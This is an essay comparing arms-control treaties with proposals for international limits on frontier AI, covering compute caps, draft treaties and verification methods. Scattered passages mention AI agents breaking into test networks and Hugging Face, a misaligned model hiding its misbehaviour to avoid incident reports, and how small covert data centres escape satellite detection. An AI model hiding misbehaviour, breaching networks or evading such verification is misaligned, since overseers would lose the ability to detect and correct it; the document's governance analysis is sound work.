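Before 1991, nuclear inspectors mainly checked what countries had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place, while Iraqi scientists ran a secret weapons programme partly on the same site. Outsiders learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts Iraq among several cases in which the pre-1991 inspection system missed undeclared facilities. In each case, either outsiders discovered the weapons programme or the government abandoned it before it had a bomb.

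The IAEA responded with a reform programme, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept the protocol give inspectors more information and wider access to help them look for undeclared sites. Inspectors also get tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies. Baker found no known major failure of the system where the protocol applies. This is good evidence, but it can't rule out a programme that nobody has found, and a country that plans to cheat may refuse the protocol.

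Inspections in North Korea worked, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still failed to stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Article X of the treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

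Countries that refuse inspections lose most civil nuclear trade. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This probably made the threat of losing trade less convincing to other countries.

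The treaty is now under strain. Iran remains a member, but by May 2026 it had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. By the last day, negotiators had dropped even a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a new arms treaty, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Members' obligations under the treaty still apply after a failed conference, so inspections continue.

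### Counting missiles

The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, involved no inspectors. Each side monitored the other by *national technical means*, methods such as satellite observation that don't need the observed country's permission. Missile silos are large and don't move, so each side could count them by satellite. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten promises of non-interference in their database of arms treaties, all in agreements between two countries.

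The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors live next to a missile factory. For thirteen years, about thirty Americans watched every truck leaving the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspection had seemed impossible for most of the Cold War. It became possible partly because the political relationship had changed and partly because inspectors only had to recognise a missile, which they could do without learning much about how it worked.

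These treaties also worked because a little cheating gained a country almost nothing. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Ten hidden warheads would have added 0.6% to that total. A large violation would have mattered but would have been hard to hide, especially because each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Baker reports that the strongest of these systems caught the few known attempts at serious violations.

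Catching a violation didn't always save the treaty. The United States accused Russia of building a missile banned by the INF Treaty, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Russia offered to keep to the main limits temporarily, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

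China is not interested in limiting its nuclear arsenal and, like the Soviet Union in 1946, has little reason to accept limits while it is behind. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and their declaration did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

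Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology without agreeing to limit weapons. According to Hatz, Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that simple methods were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust because each side risked exposing secrets. AI monitoring tools could raise the same problem if they have to be closely tailored to the model being monitored.

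### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for all its members, including the great powers. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

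Civil and forbidden uses are harder to tell apart for chemicals than for plutonium. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use outside research, but manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ink and phosgene in plastics, and both can be used as weapons or to make them. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules and sets the tightest limits on those with the fewest peaceful uses. A country can hold a total of no more than one tonne of first-schedule chemicals. OPCW inspectors visit roughly 240 industrial sites in a normal year to check that they match their declarations. Members may not trade chemicals from the first two schedules with countries outside the convention, which gave chemical companies a commercial reason to support it.

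Syria joined the convention in 2013 but didn't declare its whole chemical stockpile. It joined after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened military action. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken the last of them away by June 2014. But in April 2017 another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun, killed more than 80 people. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the investigation's renewal. The convention removed a large and dangerous stockpile, but it didn't stop the government from keeping some chemical weapons and using them.

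In theory, the convention has a strong tool for finding hidden weapons. Under Article IX, any member can request a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, which must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. A government could have as little as five days to clean up, and traces of chemical agents can survive cleaning.

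No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't request them when the suspect has a great power as its patron. Russia alone could not have blocked an inspection of Syria, because it would have needed 30 other votes, so the reluctance is more likely political. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence, risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand to open its own sites in return. A right to inspect a suspicious AI laboratory could go unused for the same reasons, particularly if the laboratory were Chinese or American. A five-day wait before inspectors got in would also give the laboratory plenty of time to move a model's weights to another building.

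### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body. Article I bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The offence therefore depends largely on purpose, which is hard to see from outside. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

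The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official guardians. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed weapons alongside existing military laboratories. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

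Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the United States had no good way to prove this without inspections. As in the invented race example, a country that expects its rival to continue has a reason to continue as well. Inspections can catch cheats, but they can also reassure an honest country's rivals.

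Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections, but the negotiations collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. According to Daley, they failed partly because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets. He says disputes over confidentiality, defensive research and export controls also played a role. A government can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample, so inspectors have no equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium to count. Countries that stay outside the convention also lose almost nothing. The convention has helped make biological weapons shameful, which may have discouraged some governments, but it couldn't stop a determined one.

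### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every country has joined, and members have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this success to scientific agreement about the danger, available substitutes, and financial help that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries.

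The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made it expensive for countries to stay out. Article 4 required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, and later to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol would find it harder each year to buy the chemicals or sell goods that used them. The threat worked because the members included most of the large producers, and it would have done little if half of the industry had stayed outside.

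Poorer countries also got more time and money. Article 5 gave them ten extra years to meet the first limits. In 1990 members set up a fund to pay the added cost of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had previously complained that rich countries had caused the damage and now wanted everyone to pay for it, though money was not their only reason for joining.

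Some producers still cheated. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, though declared production had almost stopped. Other scientists traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted, and emissions fell. The violation took about six years to notice, which was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly and using CFC-11 to make foam a little more cheaply doesn't give a factory power over other countries.

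AI differs greatly from CFCs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that AI moves faster and affects competition more immediately. Scientists also agree less about its risks, and governments can't detect a laboratory's misaligned model by sampling the air, as they can with CFC emissions. But the Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty that made joining more attractive than staying out. Access to advanced chips could give countries a reason to join an AI agreement, as trade in CFCs did for the protocol, if the countries that make the chips cooperate.

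### A pause by scientists

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory. Paul Berg of Stanford University led the group, which included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the main techniques the year before. The pause had no inspectors or fines, but no one is known to have broken it.

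About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions suited to its danger. For riskier experiments, they recommended sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules in 1976, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its federal funding. Many scientists later concluded that the original fears had been exaggerated, but the pause had lasted only about seven months and done little harm.

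This is encouraging for AI researchers who want to act before governments do, but in 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and none expected to earn billions from being first. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded in 1976, after the pause ended. The pause also had no effect on secret work, and the Soviet programme was starting to use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs while Western scientists were debating precautions.

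### Is AI more like uranium or more like biology?

People who compare AI to uranium start with chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues consider chips easier to control than data or algorithms (*Verification for International AI Governance*). Large data centers are also hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking how chips are used in training would be no harder than problems inspectors have already solved with nuclear weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical inspectorates as the best precedents for binding limits on compute.

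This side can also cite history against the objection that no adequate system exists yet. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA checks at first covered only research reactors and later expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on medium-range missiles before extending them to the long-range missiles that mattered more.

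AI resembles biology in that its knowledge and software are hard to contain. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, researchers change employers, and published methods are available to everyone. Even the Manhattan Project, under military secrecy, could not keep its main ideas from Soviet spies, as Toby Ord notes in one of the works Hatz reviewed. Hatz also lists objections that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful across the whole economy. The same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberattacks, much as a fermenter can make beer or anthrax.

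Harmful AI behavior is also harder to measure than nuclear material. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can compare with an objective standard, and that no equivalent measurement exists for harmful behavior in AI. A compute limit also becomes outdated much faster than a plutonium limit, because training keeps getting more efficient, while eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today.

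Each comparison fits a different stage of a model's life cycle. Training is closer to making plutonium, because both require a large, visible facility and take time. A frontier training run would have taken more than a month on the chips that Washington approved for Alibaba, so monthly checks would have had a good chance of detecting it before it finished. Training would be harder to detect if laboratories learned to spread it over many small data centers, which Harack and colleagues deliberately assume will be possible.

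Using a finished model inside a laboratory is closer to the biological case, because it takes few chips and a team can start within minutes. By the IAEA's reasoning about detection time, inspectors could not visit often enough. A ban on misaligned models would also share a weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, because it would depend on a property that inspectors can't measure. An agreement to prevent internal misuse would therefore have to cover either the model's training or the laboratory's records and internal controls.

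The gain from cheating may matter most, and it's the hardest to predict. Ten extra warheads changed little between countries that already had thousands. If a model that speeds up AI research gives its owner a lead that keeps growing, a small and brief violation could be decisive. Daley warns that an AI race might then have no equivalent of the nuclear balance, in which both sides accepted being vulnerable. If rivals catch up within months, as Chinese laboratories generally have so far, AI looks more like the missile competition and restraint is easier to sustain.

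| | Is the main input scarce and visible? | Can inspectors tell civil from forbidden use? | How fast can a cheat succeed? | What does a cheat gain? | What do non-members lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, plutonium and enriched uranium | Mostly, by measuring material | Days to a year with diverted material, usually years without it | A great deal from a first bomb, little from a few extra | Most civil nuclear trade |
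| Chemical weapons | Partly, since industry uses many of the ingredients | Usually, from samples and records | Probably weeks or months | Limited advantage against a protected army | Trade in some chemicals |
| Biological weapons | No | Often not, because it depends on purpose | Possibly weeks with a working laboratory | Uncertain, possibly large | Almost nothing |
| CFCs | Fairly, with few large producers and emissions that show up in the air | Yes | Quickly, but the damage takes years | Slightly cheaper products | Trade in CFCs and goods containing them |
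| Training a frontier AI model | Yes for now, because of chips and power | With difficulty, since the same chips do both | Weeks or months | Possibly a lasting lead | Nothing yet, but members could withhold chips |
| Using a finished AI model internally | No, a copy of the weights and a few hundred chips are enough | Very poorly, because no test settles whether a model is misaligned | Minutes to start, longer to profit | Faster research, which could build on itself | Nothing yet, and withholding chips would have less effect |

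## What would an international agreement have to say?

An international agreement needs rules that inspectors can check, and no test can yet settle whether a model is misaligned. The most detailed proposals therefore restrict how laboratories train models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest of these, with 15 articles and a commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they doubt that anyone will know how to align it in time.

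The draft agreement defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can safely test a model for that ability, so members would presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to show that a laboratory broke a limit, not what it intended or what the model's goals were.

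### Limits on training, chips and research

Nobody would be allowed to train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, which is 1% of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers could give an existing model at most 10^23 operations of further training. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need approval in advance. The cap would rule out models that already existed in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

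Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of a small private cluster could hardly break the cap. Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem, because 1,000 H100s at the same efficiency would reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 chips but are unsure about those with 1,000.

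Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 operations will match one of today's 10^26 runs in a little over four years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. A single invention could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

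The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over many small sites. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an official list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal, and a new technical body could exempt some of it from the cap.

### Models that already exist

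The draft does much less about internal deployment, because it lets the owners of existing models keep running them in monitored data centers. That would preserve today's chatbots, but it would also let a laboratory keep using a misaligned model it had trained before the agreement. The research limits would forbid the laboratory from using the model to invent better training methods, and the limit on further training would keep it from changing the model much. But the laboratory could still give the model control of the laboratory's security systems.

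Scher and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They say that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, or can do a large part of AI research, governments must also control its use, with more invasive checks. Their assumption already looks doubtful, because laboratories now use models extensively for research and GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into AISI's hardest test network.

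An agreement negotiated now would need a separate article on laboratories' internal use of their models. For example, each government could promise to make its laboratories register every frontier model they run, released or not. A laboratory could not give a new model access to training code or security systems until it had made a safety case for doing so. The government would also need the legal power to suspend the model. The article should count training and testing as use, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test.

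Treaties bind governments, so each member would have to put these rules into its own law. The United States did this for chemical weapons with an implementation act in 1998. The draft also requires each country to have an agency that explains the research limits to researchers and punishes violations. The United States and China would have to pass a lot of new legislation on internal use, because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act and China's generative AI measures exempt internal models.

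### Who would decide

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar draft called *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its writers say they are not policymakers and don't know international law well. The draft sets the same limits on compute and chips but spreads power more widely.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
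|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | A 15-seat council, mostly by majority vote: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries |
| How does a laboratory get approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations? | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree | A new agency approves it, or lets 30 days pass without replying or asking for more time |
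| Who learns the details of the run? | The technical body and both governments | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |
| What research do the limits cover? | Work that materially advances superintelligence or undermines the checks | Also any gain in the efficiency of using AI, and all approaches other than machine learning |
| How can members amend the text? | The council agrees to the change | Every member accepts it, or none objects within 90 days of the council's recommendation |

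A council of only the United States and China could decide faster than a council of fifteen countries, and the two would be more willing to sign an agreement that they control. But inspectors could visit a suspicious site only if both countries agreed, so either could block inspections of its own sites. The fifteen-country council could order the visit by majority vote. The two-country council could fix this by taking away a member's vote on inspections of its own sites. The other country would then decide alone, but the draft agreement allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any country, which would limit harassment.

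### Which countries would have to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. An agreement between just those two countries could therefore work at first, giving them about that long to bring in others.

The best third member would be a country that supplies chips or chipmaking machines, because it could help keep outsiders from catching up. The draft tracks new chips from the factory onwards, so it would need early cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan could take part despite its disputed status. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes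 the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Countries that host large data centers would also have to join soon, or a laboratory could move its model to one that hadn't. To press them to join, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it. This would put less pressure on a country that only wanted to run an existing model, since it might already have enough chips and could download published weights.

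### Lifting the limits, or leaving

Finke reviewed earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. These treaties mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. An AI agreement would need to specify when it should end, because a cap that outlasts the danger wastes the benefits of better AI. Governments may disagree about when the danger has passed if one signs because it fears misaligned models and another because it fears mass unemployment.

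Finke compares several conditions for raising the cap. An expiry date is easy to check, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also easy to check, but it would be weak evidence that more powerful models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research and other preparations would track the danger best, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and governments might not accept the verdict of an expert panel.

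Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Scher and colleagues set no end date. They suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence.

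A sceptical government would find Finke's version easier to sign, but one side could probably end it by refusing an extension. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a compute cap alone would also stop working in less than five years, so members would have to restrict research as well or lower the cap each year.

Either proposal would also let a member leave early if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke recommends four months' notice because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center. If an outsider started building one, members would have time to leave and resume training before it overtook them. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice, and would require the departing country to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country that believes its vital interests are at stake seems unlikely to give these up, as North Korea's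 exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests.

### Lighter agreements

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch a path that begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China. It would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs and deployments. Later they would negotiate a cap and test ways to verify it. The early steps could do more about internal deployment than the cap would, if "deployment" included use inside a laboratory.

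Governments might also prefer a lighter agreement on *incident notification*, which would require each to warn the others when an AI system caused serious trouble. The US-China incident channel could grow into such an agreement. *Physical AI* (2026), a paper on AI in robots and other machines, lists elements of such cooperation, including shared categories of incident, compatible records and a reliable way to identify the model involved. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests common risk categories modelled on the IAEA's severity scale for nuclear accidents. Officials would also need practice, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have joined multinational exercises involving AI.

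Governments can only pass on what they know, so both countries would first need national reporting rules. The US government also has little capacity to find problems itself. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the yearly budget of the main US AI testing center at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for AISI. China has recently required security tests and safeguards against loss of control, but it divides oversight among several agencies.

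Even with good reporting laws, notification would not help against a misaligned model used in secret until the model caused an incident that someone recognised. A model that hid its misbehaviour well would never trigger a warning.

Governments could instead agree on minimum safety standards that each enforces on its own laboratories. A home government could find a secret model more directly, because it can demand records and enter the building. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes that countries recognise each other's rules and review them regularly. *Physical AI* favours making evidence and investigations compatible, without countries automatically accepting each other's approvals. This second approach suits rivals better, since the United States would be unlikely to accept China's assurance that a Chinese model was safe.

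A government that wanted its own laboratory to win could ignore violations of shared standards, and its rivals might never find out. But governments also have selfish reasons to enforce some of the standards, because a laboratory's AI agents could attack companies and hospitals in the laboratory's own country. Standards aimed at that danger would help even if enforcement were uneven.

A *joint research project* would be the most ambitious of these designs. In Finke's version, an international project takes over frontier development and can spend more on safety without fear of falling behind. Having staff from several countries would make it hard to hide a misaligned model inside the project. The staff could do nothing about a secret model elsewhere, so everyone outside the project would still need limits. Finke warns that the project would require cooperation that may be unprecedented, and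 that it could become powerful compared with any single member. Governments could more easily agree on a project limited to alignment research. That project would give every laboratory better tests but would not reveal what any of them was running.

### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that under a cap the world would do without some useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Letting people keep using existing models and exempting medical and other specialised AI would reduce these losses. But a more capable general model might find treatments that a specialised one would miss, and people who are ill now can't wait decades for them.

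Scher and colleagues also accept that governments could abuse the agreement's powers. Officials would monitor large data centers, interview researchers and track where they work, and a government could use that information against its critics. They reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This reply is persuasive only if someone might soon build a superintelligence that obeys its owner. People who doubt that will reasonably worry more about the surveillance.

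Inspections could leak secrets as well. To get approval for a run, a developer would have to submit all its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. The technical body would then share information about the run with Washington and Beijing. The list of approved techniques would limit the damage, because a developer could not use a new method worth stealing. An article on internal use would expose more sensitive information, including how a laboratory protects its most capable models.

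Opponents of any cap may question how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task, so most put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues also point out that societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. That is a fair answer, but precautions are justified only if they work. If some parties kept developing AI in secret, the world would still face much of the danger after giving up the benefits of further development.

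Others would rather build better defenses, as societies do against most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps with engineered diseases, may stay much cheaper than any defense against them. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers might get the new tools first. These are good reasons to delay particular AI abilities, but they don't show that a halt has to last for decades.

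Governments could also wait until the danger is clearer, but nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and governments can more easily prevent a training run than control a model that already exists. Events in the year since the draft appeared support this objection, because an agreement now has to cover internal use, which in 2025 it could arguably have left mostly alone.

Some laboratories hope that AI systems will soon do alignment research, so that a short pause would be enough. This plan relies on internal deployment, and Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be trustworthy or capable enough. They may be right, but completely banning the use of AI for alignment research would also slow the research needed to lift the limits. An agreement could allow this use in sealed environments if people reviewed the results before using any of them in the next model.

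## How could compliance be checked, including inside a laboratory?

Governments could probably detect a large secret training run with existing tools, because such a run takes tens of thousands of chips and enough electricity for a town. They don't yet have a reliable way to find out what a foreign laboratory is doing with a model it has already trained. Engineers are building tools for this, but most need years of work, and many would require rival countries to let inspectors in.

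### How big a secret site would have to be

Nvidia's H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, or 3.5 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, take about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a laboratory would need about 29,000 chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, 29,000 would continuously draw about 29 MW, as much as roughly 24,000 American homes. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and the equipment needed to remove it reveals the site. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

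Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centers. It found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
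| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | A very large site |
| 29,000 | 29 MW | 100 days | 1 day | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | 3 days | The same, but near the limit |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 290 days | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites are much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one, such as the cap of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose.

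### What governments can see from outside

Electricity records can narrow the search for data centers, because a data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, while most businesses use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. A foreign government would also need the local utility's help, or a spy, to get the records.

Sales records can show who owns many chips even when their location is unknown. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would reduce the number of untraced chips to around a million. That would be enough for more than 30 training runs of 29,000 chips each, although the untraced chips may be scattered among many small owners.

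These methods are ready to use, and they reveal little about the country being watched, since outsiders see only buildings, power use and purchases. The watching country may give up more secrecy, because it may have to expose a source to make an accusation. None of these methods reliably shows what the chips are computing. A state that tried hard might also hide a site of 10,000 chips or more, though Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

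### What inspectors could learn on site

Inspectors inside a data center can count its chips, check them for tampering, and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start doing this immediately if they gave each other access. They would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for data centers, because only a few factories make advanced chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement.

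Inspectors would use *compute accounting* to learn what a site did with its chips, since a chip count shows only what the site could do. The method resembles the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. The operator logs every job, and inspectors check the log and work out whether the unverified chip time is enough for a violation. For example, a site with 30,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available over 100 days. If inspectors can verify 97% of them, the remaining 90,000 are enough for about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is 3% of a 10^26 limit but three times a 10^24 limit, so inspectors could rule out a violation only under the higher limit.

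Staff may also know about work that the log leaves out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These three need relatively little preparation. Their main weakness is that they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

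Inspections reveal far more of the host's secrets than satellites do, especially at military sites. Inspectors can report only on the places the host lets them enter.

Good inspectors would be expensive. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the nuclear and chemical inspectorates pay $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Two hundred inspectors at $500,000 would cost $100 million a year. Governments could afford that, since the chips for one 29,000-chip site would cost about $900 million at 2025 prices. It would be harder to keep inspectors from leaving for the laboratories they inspect.

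### What hardware could prove

Hardware could do some of this checking with fewer people on site. One of the simplest things to check is a chip's location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most about 1,000 km away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips don't protect such keys well enough against a wealthy state. Location tracking, which the Chip Security Act could require for exported chips, also doesn't reveal what a chip is doing.

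A *cryptographic commitment* can make records of use harder to falsify. It is a short string computed from a file, such as a model's weights or a day's log, and any change to the file produces a different string. The laboratory keeps the file and gives inspectors the string, which reveals nothing useful by itself. If the inspectors later have doubts, the laboratory produces the file and they check that it matches the string. This check reveals later changes to a record but not whether the record was false from the start, so a device that both sides trust has to create the commitment.

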